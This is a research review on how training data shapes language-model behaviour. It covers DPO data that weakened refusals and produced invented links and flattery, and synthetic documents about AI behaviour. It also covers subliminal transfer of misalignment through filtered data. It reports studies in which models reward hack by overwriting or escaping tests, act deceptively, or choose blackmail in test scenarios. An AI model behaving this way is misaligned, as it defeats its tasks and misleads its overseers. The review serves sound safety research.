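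Min and colleagues then applied the length test to the original labels. People reviewed the 100 most suspicious pairs and judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. Of the other suspicious pairs, 38 had correct labels and 15 were ties, so deleting every suspicious pair would also remove good data. Reversing the labels of harmful pairs improved the reward model's accuracy on the targeted validation sets. Min and colleagues did not train a chat model with the corrected reward model, so the effect on sycophancy in a chat model is unknown.

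Deleting harmful pairs had a small benefit in another test. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs of summaries. Removing the 10% with the most harmful influence raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. They had left out the original posts to save computation, so the model had no source to compare each summary with.

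They also tried the simpler gradient comparison that Zhang and colleagues used, which ignores curvature. It was better than the full influence function at finding helpful pairs. Removing the 30% it ranked highest left the reward model guessing at chance level. But it was no better than random selection at finding harmful pairs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of score identified a harmful third of the data, so its reliability may depend on the dataset and on whether the model is learning to score answers or to write them.

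## A preference dataset that raised test scores and weakened refusals

An influence function can find mislabelled pairs only if someone supplies validation examples that target the fault, so developers have to know what they are looking for. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (June 2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire, which makes tools for studying the internal workings of AI models, tried to find faults that nobody had named in advance. They examined Dolci Instruct DPO (Dolci), a set of 259,922 preference pairs that the Allen Institute for AI built for its open OLMo 3 models. Training on Dolci improved models' scores on skill tests but also made them more willing to answer harmful requests.

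### How Dolci's developers picked the chosen answers

*Olmo 3* (2025), the models' technical report, describes two main ways of making a preference pair. One takes the chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, on the assumption that the larger model writes better answers. No person or judge rated these answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 124,942 pairs made this way, just under half of the total. Geng and colleagues had already tested the same rule with smaller models.

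For most of the other half, GPT-4.1 judged answers from several models. The developers' first attempt at this gave no gains over the previous OLMo's preference data and did some harm. They suspected that almost all the answers were good, which left little contrast within a pair. They then included answers from weaker models for every prompt and always used the worst-rated answer as the rejected one. Another 10,000 pairs are longer conversations in which a stronger and a weaker model each wrote a version of the last turn.

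Both ways of making pairs favour long answers. The developers therefore limited the difference in length between the two answers to 100 tokens in the chat and conversation pairs. They chose the mix of prompts by training models on nine candidate mixes and comparing the results.

"Chosen" in Dolci therefore means either that a stronger model wrote the answer or that GPT-4.1 preferred it. In either case, the answer may not reflect the behavior the developers wanted. This matters most for the 26,671 prompts, about a tenth of the set, that come from three safety collections. If the large model complies with a harmful request and the small one refuses, the size rule labels the compliant answer as better.

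The size rule doesn't always improve skill either. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) applied it to the preference data for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, and the average benchmark score changed by only 0.15%.

### Safety scores before and after

Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's companion set of instructions and answers, then on the preference pairs with DPO. They also ran DPO on two OLMo models, starting from the published SFT versions. They trained a fourth model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, on the older Tülu 3 preference data instead of Dolci.

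The skill score is the average accuracy on 17 tests of mathematics, science and reasoning. The safety score is the average over five benchmarks, most of which test whether a model complies with harmful requests, often disguised ones. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless requests from WildJailbreak, a set that also contains harmful ones.

| Model | Stage | Skill (%) | Safety (%) | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
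|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 40.4 | 84.9 | 15.7 | 88.8 |
| | DPO | 43.4 | 75.8 | 21.7 | 98.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | SFT | 54.1 | 87.4 | 12.0 | 89.6 |
| | DPO | 62.9 | 83.0 | 13.2 | 98.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | SFT | 58.8 | 90.4 | 9.0 | 90.0 |
| | DPO | 69.8 | 81.5 | 14.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Tülu 3 data) | SFT | 50.7 | 91.1 | 7.4 | 88.4 |
| | DPO | 62.3 | 77.5 | 19.7 | 97.6 |

After DPO, all four models were more skilled but less safe. They also answered more harmless requests, so they had become less inclined to refuse in general. Part of that change is an improvement, since the SFT models had refused about a tenth of the harmless requests.

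The OLMo developers' own figures only partly agree with Bhalla and colleagues' results. After DPO, the safety average fell from 92.1 to 88.9 for the 32-billion-parameter model but rose slightly, from 89.5 to 89.9, for the 7-billion-parameter model. The developers used different tests, and Bhalla and colleagues had retrained the DPO versions themselves. In the developers' tables, the larger model's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score also rose from 42.2 to 69.7, a gain large enough to make a three-point fall in one safety average easy to accept or overlook.

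### Reading the pairs through the model

Bhalla and colleagues wanted to predict such changes from the pairs alone, before preference training. Their method starts with activations, the model's internal lists of numbers, such as the hidden states RDS+ uses. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, learns to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary. These entries, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as an apology or a passage of scripture.

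They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the Llama model as it stood after SFT. It had about 65,000 features, with about 128 active on a typical token, and it captured 83% of the variation in the model's activations on Dolci. Concepts that lie in the other 17% are invisible to the method. (The main text and the appendix disagree about which layer the activations came from and which text the autoencoder trained on, which would complicate an exact repeat.)

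Single features can be very narrow, so the method then grouped features that tend to be active together. The resulting 814 groups serve as its concepts. Another model, GPT-5-mini, read examples and wrote a description of what they had in common.

The researchers then sorted the pairs into 512 topics by adding up each concept's activity across both answers. This sum is the same whichever answer was preferred, so the topics contain no information about the preference labels.

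To measure what the labels favour, they gave each feature a value for each pair. The value is +1 if the feature is active on more than 1% of the chosen answer's tokens but not of the rejected answer's, −1 if the reverse holds, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the features in a concept gives a number u between −1 and 1. The predicted signal for a concept within a topic is

Δ = average u inside the topic − average u in all other topics

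Suppose, with invented numbers, that the refusal concept averages −0.30 among pairs about crime stories and −0.05 elsewhere. Then Δ is −0.25, so the labels disfavor refusal more strongly in crime stories than in the rest of the data. Subtracting the outside average removes effects common to the whole dataset. For example, longer answers activate more features, so if chosen answers were generally longer, the labels would otherwise appear to favor many concepts at once. As a last check, the researchers split the data in half and kept only the results that had the same sign in both halves.

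They call this the feature-conditioned view. For a second, prompt-conditioned view, they start from the prompts. They group features that appear in similar prompts, select the pairs whose prompts express a group most strongly, and compare how chosen and rejected answers differ in those pairs with how they differ in the other pairs. This can distinguish data that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests from data that teaches it to refuse ordinary requests for advice.

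### How good the predictions were

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues sampled answers to Dolci's prompts from the model before and after DPO, and measured how much each concept's activity had changed. The feature view's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9), and the prompt view's for 58% (R² = 0.58). Many of the prompt groups contain only about 260 pairs, or 0.1% of the data, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. An average over so few pairs is also likely to be noisier.

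The R² of 0.9 measures how well the method predicts shifts in features, not how well it predicts a model's behavior. The method can predict that text resembling a refusal will become rarer in answers on some topic, but someone still has to read the preference pairs and decide whether that change is a loss of caution or a welcome drop in needless refusals.

The fit is also less surprising than it looks, because the method measures the difference between chosen and rejected answers, and DPO trains the model on that same difference. The test prompts came from Dolci too, so the result doesn't show how well the forecast would hold for prompts from other sources. Bhalla and colleagues don't report how well a simpler predictor, such as a count of common phrases, would have done on the same test.

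Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result because it is building these techniques into its product, Silico. *Predictive Data Debugging*, which announced the research, invites developers to sign up for Silico. However, the safety findings are based on public data and mostly public models, so other researchers can check them.

### Faults that few people would test for

The researchers used the two views to find groups of pairs to read. Many of the pairs that weakened refusals contain a harmful request in a fictional setting. The chosen answer accepts the fiction and helps, while the rejected answer refuses. After DPO, the model complied with a request about an illegally modified gun, framed as research for a thriller, that it had previously refused.

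The prompt view also showed four stranger patterns, and the researchers wrote 100 test prompts for each. In one group of pairs, users ask for resources on sensitive subjects such as stigma, and the chosen answers are full of links. In another, users ask about physics, and the chosen answer starts by praising the question or telling the user that their confusion is a sign of deep thinking. A third group teaches the model about particular AI benchmarks, which could make later test results less reliable. In the last group, users request crude fan fiction in which a character passes gas in a pond and kills the fish; the chosen answer tells the story, and the rejected answer is a polite refusal.

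| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | After the best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| invented links, total | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| praise for users who ask pseudo-physics questions (1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| crude fan-fiction content (1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

The links are the clearest case of a rating that rewarded an answer for seeming good. A judge that can't open links can't distinguish a real source from an invented one, and a list of sources makes an answer seem thorough. The size rule has the same weakness, because a larger model may just be better at producing links that look right.

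The flattery shows how narrow such an effect can be. It appeared on physics prompts that contained nonsense equations, where the praise score rose by less than one point from near the bottom of the scale. DPO made little difference on a general set of 15 sycophancy tests, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded, correctly on average, that the data had not made the model more sycophantic.

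### Which repairs worked

To study the loss of refusals, Bhalla and colleagues scored how strongly each answer refuses. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, then measured how far each answer's activations point in that direction.

The simplest repair was to drop the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer refused most strongly compared with the chosen one. In Dolci, that is about 13,000 pairs. Another repair, reward shaping, keeps all the pairs but changes how much each one teaches. It adds an offset to the margin in the DPO loss:

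offset = λ · (refusal score of the chosen answer − refusal score of the rejected answer)

Suppose λ is −2 and the chosen answer scores one standard deviation lower on refusal than the rejected one. The offset is then +2, which has the same effect on the loss as if the model had already learned most of this preference. At the start of training, the pair's weight in the model's updates is therefore 0.12 instead of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the chosen answer scores one standard deviation higher on refusal, the weight is 0.88. Reward shaping can therefore train a model to refuse more than the original labels would, whereas dropping pairs can only remove what the model would have learned from them.

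| Model | Harmful answers (%): DPO / pairs dropped / reward shaping | Harmless requests answered (%): DPO / pairs dropped / reward shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7 / 15.6 / 4.0 | 98.8 / 96.0 / 84.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 13.2 / 5.8 / 1.4 | 98.0 / 93.2 / 80.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 14.3 / 5.1 / 3.4 | 100.0 / 97.6 / 96.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.7 / 5.0 / 0.3 | 97.6 / 94.0 / 85.6 |

Both repairs kept skill scores within about a point of ordinary DPO. Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping, which cut harmful answers the most, but three of the four models then refused more harmless requests than they had before DPO. With dropping pairs, all four models answered more harmless requests than their SFT versions and gave harmful answers no more often, although the harmful rate was almost identical for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The figures for the two smaller models are the best of several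 settings, which makes both repairs look somewhat better than they are.

The success of dropping pairs is also the best evidence of why refusals weakened. A small part of the data caused much of the decline, and models trained without it kept nearly all of their gains in skill.

Other repairs were less reliable. Steering, which adds the refusal direction to the model's activations during training, only lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers from 19.7% to 17.9%. A revised version that steered on the rejected answers lowered it to 8.8%. Training with a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour did not consistently improve refusals.

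The repairs for the four stranger patterns mostly failed. The only statistically reliable improvement came from removing the 9,732 pairs with links in the chosen answer, and that undid only about 15% of the increase in invented links. Removing the fan-fiction pairs made almost no difference, and the researchers found a much larger group of similar stories in the earlier SFT data. They suspect that if a model has already learned a habit from the SFT data, related pairs can strengthen it even after the obvious ones are removed.

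Fixing one habit also changed related ones. When the researchers tried to reduce bold text, for example, the model often used fewer tables and emojis too.

### The planted goblins

The researchers also planted faults in the training data. In one test, they rewrote about 5% of the SFT answers to include the word "goblin" and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with pairs in which only the chosen answer mentioned goblins. The trained model brought up goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. Four kinds of repair, including reward shaping and removing individual words from training, greatly reduced these mentions.

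The experiment in the paper tests whether the method can fix a known fault, though Goodfire describes it as proof that the method can both find and fix one. The researchers already knew about the goblins and built the direction for detecting them from separate examples written for that purpose. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether searching through concepts would have led an uninformed user to the goblins, although a word that appears in thousands of chosen answers should be relatively easy to find.

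### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced an earlier method, which works when developers can name the trait that worries them. The researchers give a model pairs of opposite instructions, for example to flatter the user and to avoid flattery, and collect its answers to the same questions under both. A judge model removes answers that didn't follow the instructions. The persona vector for sycophancy is the average activation on the flattering answers minus the average on the others.

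To rate a fine-tuning dataset, they compare each training answer y with the answer y′ that the untrained model would give to the same prompt x:

projection difference = average of [h(x, y) − h(x, y′)] · v

Here h is the average activation over an answer's tokens, and v is the persona vector scaled to length 1. If the training answers average 3 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers average 1, the difference is 2, and training should make the model more sycophantic. If the model already averages 3, the same data should change little. The score therefore depends on the model being trained, unlike the ratings used to build Dolci.

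Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that the projection difference correlated strongly with how much models showed sycophancy, hallucination and a malicious trait the researchers called "evil" after fine-tuning. Bhalla and colleagues object that earlier work of this kind mostly used small, artificial datasets built to contain the unwanted trait, where the signal should be easier to see than in a large mixture like Dolci. A projection is also hard to interpret alone, because almost any dataset may score above zero on a given vector. Developers first have to train the model on several known datasets to learn what a given score means.

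### Predicting changes in a model's values

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 study from the MATS research programme, avoids this problem by comparing many traits within one dataset. The researchers tested OLMo 3 7B at each stage of training on 43,960 requests. Each request set two values against each other, such as playfulness and sensitivity about mental health. A judge model recorded which value each answer favoured, and a Bradley–Terry model ranked 265 values from the results.

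Safety-related values rose in the ranking during SFT, fell during DPO, and changed little during reinforcement learning. This supports Bhalla and colleagues' findings on the model whose safety average had not dropped in the OLMo developers' own evaluation.

The researchers then tried to predict the changes. For each preference pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the chosen answer's, projected the difference onto a vector for each value, and averaged over the dataset. The predicted ranking of changes generally correlated with the real one, and using 1% of the data gave similar predictions. Still, they call their results "somewhat inconclusive", partly because refusals complicate the measure. For many safety-related values, a refusal counts as the strongest expression of the value, so a model that refuses less will score lower on all of them at once. The values still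 tended to move together on new requests that avoided refusals, though less so.

They also compared activations with text embeddings, which represent a text's meaning without using the student model. Embeddings did better for SFT and activations did better for DPO. Embeddings failed on a dataset of faulty code. Training on that dataset weakened some safety-related values, although every prompt looked harmless. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on standard instruction datasets with no hidden fault can weaken refusals too.

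Tracing a behaviour to individual preference pairs explained less than the researchers had hoped. After DPO, OLMo began to agree with users who described delusions. The pair with the highest attribution score favoured answering over refusing, which is consistent with that change. But the pair with the lowest score favoured refusing, and the scores don't explain why the first kind of pair had more influence than the second.

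The effect of a preference dataset seems to depend partly on how its answers compare with what the model would have said anyway. When the researchers reversed the labels on 16,000 of the OLMo pairs, the model's values changed more than they had with the original labels, this time towards refusal, so it was apparently easier to make this model more cautious than less. In another test, they trained it on HH-Harmless, a preference dataset in which the chosen answers are safer than the rejected ones. The model became less safe, because even the chosen answers were much less safe than its own.

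## Harmful text and synthetic documents about AI behaviour

Ratings of content can also mislead developers earlier in training, when they decide which text to leave out of pretraining and which to add. Filtering out harmful text is still common. Beam's developers, for example, removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from its pretraining text (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Some researchers now also add synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well.

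Both practices assume that a model's behaviour will resemble its training text. This is often true right after pretraining, but later training can shrink, remove or reverse the effect. Nearly all the outcomes here are measures of behaviour.

### Toxic text that made detoxification easier

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a mix of C4, a cleaned web crawl, and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the proportion of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models at each level. Their rating was crude because they counted all of C4 as clean and all of 4chan as toxic.

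The models then continued 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and an automatic scorer rated the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100. The researchers also tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's activations away from a "toxicity" direction as it generates text.

| Treatment | Toxigen: clean model / 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean model / 10% 4chan |
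|---|---|---|
| none | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 |
| prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 |
| SFT | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 |
| weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 |
| strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but any of the treatments made it less toxic than the clean model. Steering worked best with about 10% 4chan data, and the benefit shrank above that.

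Strong steering exaggerates the advantage because it damaged the 4chan model's general ability more, raising its loss on ordinary web text to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering (loss 2.85) with the clean model under strong steering. The 4chan model was still far less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result is more convincing because the two models' losses were almost equal and the 4chan model was much less toxic on both tests.

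Li and colleagues explain the benefit by how cleanly a model represents toxicity. A model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

entanglement of i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for slang. Steering 10 units away from toxicity then also moves the model 8 units away from slang, which damages harmless text. If the overlap is only 0.2, the side effect is 2 units.

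In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve features, rare features were highly entangled, and adding more data about them reduced the entanglement. The evidence from the OLMo models is less direct. Simple classifiers applied to the models' activations recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, when the training data included an added 25% of 4chan text. But these models also trained on more text, and no comparison model received extra harmless forum posts instead. Some of the benefit might therefore come from informal language in general.

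### Filtering compared with rewriting

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also found that removing harmful text was not enough. They rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) with both a language model and a small classifier, and kept the higher score. Quality classifiers such as FineWeb-Edu's use the same technique to select for skill.

They rewrote the harmful pages instead of discarding them. For pages with scores of 1 to 3, a model added context and explained the harm. For example, a page showing a historical postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives a reason. They also turned these dialogues into articles about ethics, a set called moral education.

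They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them instruction and safety training. At that point, all the models they compared answered almost no harmful requests. The differences appeared after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which contained nothing harmful:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|
| unfiltered | 38.8 |
| only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
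| safe pages plus rewritten ones | 33.6 |
| the same plus refusals | 25.1 |
| the same plus moral education | 20.0 |

Keeping only the safest pages made the model slightly worse, while adding rewritten versions of the harmful pages made it better. Maini and colleagues argue that a model never exposed to harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Inserting a warning tag throughout harmful passages during pretraining lowered the rate further, to about 8%. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%.

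The refusal dialogues closely resemble the test, so part of their benefit may come from practising the tested task. The researchers also added the new kinds of text one after another, so the table doesn't show what each would have done alone.

Both studies found a use for harmful text in pretraining. Li and colleagues measured abusive language, while Maini and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, so a model could improve on one measure and not the other.

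### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

Much of what people write about AI describes systems that deceive their developers or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether such text teaches a model to expect an AI assistant to behave badly and then to behave that way itself. They wrote 4,174 test questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

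For 2,671 of the questions, they had other models write articles, stories and lectures about AI systems in similar situations. The AI acts well in about 7.5 million of these documents and badly in about 7.4 million. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, adding the documents about good behaviour to one and those about bad behaviour to a second, at about 1% of the training text. For another model, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

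| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents (%) | Other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The effect carried over to questions without matching documents, although these had the same two-option format.

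Much of the benefit survived SFT and DPO, which followed the OLMo 3 recipe. When the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary-text model after post-training, a reversal like the one in the 4chan experiment. Documents about well-behaved AI lowered average skill scores by 2 to 4 points. Each condition had only one pretraining run.

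OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found narrower effects. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, on 230,000 of the same documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. One version received good examples, another bad examples and a third neither. All three then went through reasoning training that included no safety data.

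The three versions still ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but with smaller gaps. On most of the more varied chat tests, good and bad examples gave similar results, and both versions did at least as well as the one without extra documents. Average scores on tests in which the model acts as an agent did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making the subject of AI alignment more prominent. If so, covering the subject at all mattered more in those chat tests than whether the AI in the documents behaved well.

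### Documents about reward hacking

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. It studied reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of a task. One set of invented documents (149.9 million tokens) described Claude as a habitual reward hacker, and another (92.3 million tokens) said that Claude never reward hacks. Both sets discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it.

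The researchers trained several pretrained models on each set and gave them tasks that invited cheating or exaggeration. A Haiku model's rate of reward hacking was 4.1% before this training, 7.2% after training on the documents that encouraged reward hacking, and 2.9% after training on those that discouraged it. The results were less consistent across the other models. The first set did not increase reward hacking in one large model, and the second did not reduce it in the smallest.

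They then gave the Haiku models a simple form of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting. Documents that encouraged reward hacking now increased political sycophancy, in which the model matches its answers to the user's stated politics, and documents that discouraged reward hacking reduced it. Serious cheating was rare. The model trained on documents that encouraged reward hacking tried to overwrite the tests for its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained without extra documents.

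More realistic post-training removed the increase in test overwriting and nearly all of the increase in deception. Smaller effects on ordinary reward hacking and sycophancy sometimes remained, more often after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Hu and colleagues applied supervised training and reinforcement learning separately, and expect that a full sequence of both would remove more of these effects.

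### Compassion for animals

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) used a far smaller set of 2,500 to 3,000 documents. The documents, which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote from a template, were policy memos, research abstracts and similar texts that link AI assistants with concern for animal welfare. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on them and tested it on 26 questions, such as how a city should relocate a colony of foxes. An AI judge scored the answers on criteria that included reducing harm and acknowledging that animals can suffer.

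The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, while one trained on a similar number of questions and compassionate answers scored 40.4%. This comparison favours the documents because they supplied 5.12 million tokens of training signal, compared with 0.19 million for the answers.

After fine-tuning on 2,500 unrelated examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was not significant. The documents may still have had some lasting effect, because both models had trained on material about compassion. In a separate comparison, Brazilek and Tidmarsh used a control model trained on documents about urban density. After 5,000 unrelated examples, the model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the control scored 44.8%.

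### When later training points the other way

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried a harder test than unrelated fine-tuning, using fine-tuning data that contradicted the documents. Their models had to choose ships for trading runs, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has roughly 100 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

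Replacing 164 of those examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

Documents are more useful when the fine-tuning examples support them. Anthropic combined 41 million tokens of documents with sets of 1,250 to 80,000 fine-tuning examples of aligned behaviour. At every set size, the combination led to less harmful behaviour in agent tests than the examples alone.

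*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied a harder case, emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to reward hack can also become deceptive or willing to help with harmful plans. One remedy is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to reward hack, but it mostly doesn't develop the wider misbehaviour.

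Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could provide the same protection in advance. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct because it helps developers find and fix faults. The model seemed to accept this view. It spoke more favourably of reward hacking, defended the view in debates and approved more of its own cheating.

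They then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which rewarded the model for tricks such as ending the program before the tests ran. To measure wider misalignment, they averaged scores from automated conversations and from two scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 without the documents and between 0.37 and 0.55 with them, where higher is worse, so the documents did not protect against wider misalignment. Inoculation prompting kept the score close to that of models that never learned to cheat.

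Part of the gap existed before the reinforcement learning, mainly in the blackmail scenario. When the researchers left that scenario out, the models trained on the documents still scored significantly worse.

Jose and Stastny suspect that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. Pretraining text presumably already links reward hacking with bad intentions. To test the idea, they wrote about 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine whether an act is right. The original model seemed to lack this association. After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons much more often. The experiments used only one model and one set of programming problems. A larger or more specific set of documents might work better.

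### The same message in better and worse documents

None of these studies varied the documents' rated quality while keeping their message fixed. To isolate the effect of quality, researchers could collect many documents that make the same claims about AI behaviour, rate how well each is written, and train separate models on the best, the worst and a random selection, using the same number of tokens for each. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the usual quality ratings help in choosing documents of this kind.

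Brazilek and Tidmarsh came closest to testing whether higher-rated documents produce better-behaved models. They gave three models the same template and trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on 1,000 documents from each. It scored 46.7% for compassion with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's documents, 38.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% with Grok-4-Fast's. They attribute the gap to data quality, but they had no independent rating of the documents and ran the training only once per set. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also the judge, so the gap may partly reflect the bias described in *Preference Leakage*, where a judge favours models trained on its own output. The three models may also have emphasised different points in their documents or passed on traits that a reader wouldn't notice in the text.

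Two other comparisons varied the form of the documents. Tice and colleagues trained a model on 5,219 long stories with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. The stories improved the model's choices much less than short documents about specific dilemmas did, even though the stories contained more tokens. But the two sets also differed in subject and in how closely they resembled the test, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the writing's quality from the effect of its message.

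Baines and colleagues replaced examples of an AI following two of the charter's seven rules with general descriptions, keeping the rules and the number of tokens the same. Fine-tuning included no examples of these two rules. Documents with the examples raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the two rules from 19% to 53%, and documents with only descriptions raised it less. A well-written description might be rated highly and still teach the behaviour less effectively than a plain example.

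Anthropic reports that revising training answers to improve their quality consistently improved alignment, and it considers both quality and diversity crucial. That finding concerns the answers in fine-tuning data, which show the model what to do. It does not establish whether documents about AI behaviour would be more effective if they were better written.

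## Filtered examples that still pass on bad behaviour

When developers find unwanted behaviour in synthetic training data, they usually delete the examples that show it. This works only if a student model learns nothing from an example beyond what a reader can see in it. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers removed every sign they could find of a trait, and the students often acquired it anyway. Most of these experiments measure behaviour, though some use a harmless preference, such as a favourite animal, as a stand-in.

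### Number lists from a teacher that loves owls

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a version of GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in a strict format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt, and asked the copy in many different ways what its favourite animal was.

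Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a summary of the version published in *Nature*, reports results for favourite animals and trees. The student mentioned the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite mentioned that same animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the change.

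Cloud and colleagues call the effect subliminal learning, and they found that it can pass on harmful behaviour too. In one test, they had a misaligned teacher write the number lists and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers. In another, a teacher that had become misaligned by learning to write insecure code wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. They kept only solutions with correct answers and reasoning that seemed aligned. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

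They also searched the data for signs of the traits. AI classifiers could not reliably detect the traits, and neither could a model given the examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them. They also read many examples by hand and found no signs of the traits.

In a discussion of the work, Cloud and colleagues mention that they failed to pass on some traits, including wealth-seeking. A reader who repeated the owl experiment found that the student also named owls more often, about 1% of the time, when asked for its *least* favourite animal. Part of the apparent preference may therefore be a general tendency to say "owl". Such a tendency can't explain why students of misaligned teachers gave harmful answers.

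### Why the teacher and student need a common origin

Training on number lists from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. The effect also did not occur between GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, although all three split text into the same tokens. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. This pattern suggests that the lists did not contain a general code for owls, because other capable models should have been able to learn one too.

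Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and one small training step, Δ_T, gives the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the number prompts change with its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

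Δ_S = α · JᵀJ Δ_T

where α is a positive step size. The overlap between the two movements is

Δ_T · Δ_S = α · ‖JΔ_T‖²

which cannot be negative. Since Δ_T points in the direction that lowers the teacher's original training loss, a small enough step by the student lowers that loss too, or at worst leaves it unchanged. This holds for any prompts, including prompts unrelated to the trait.

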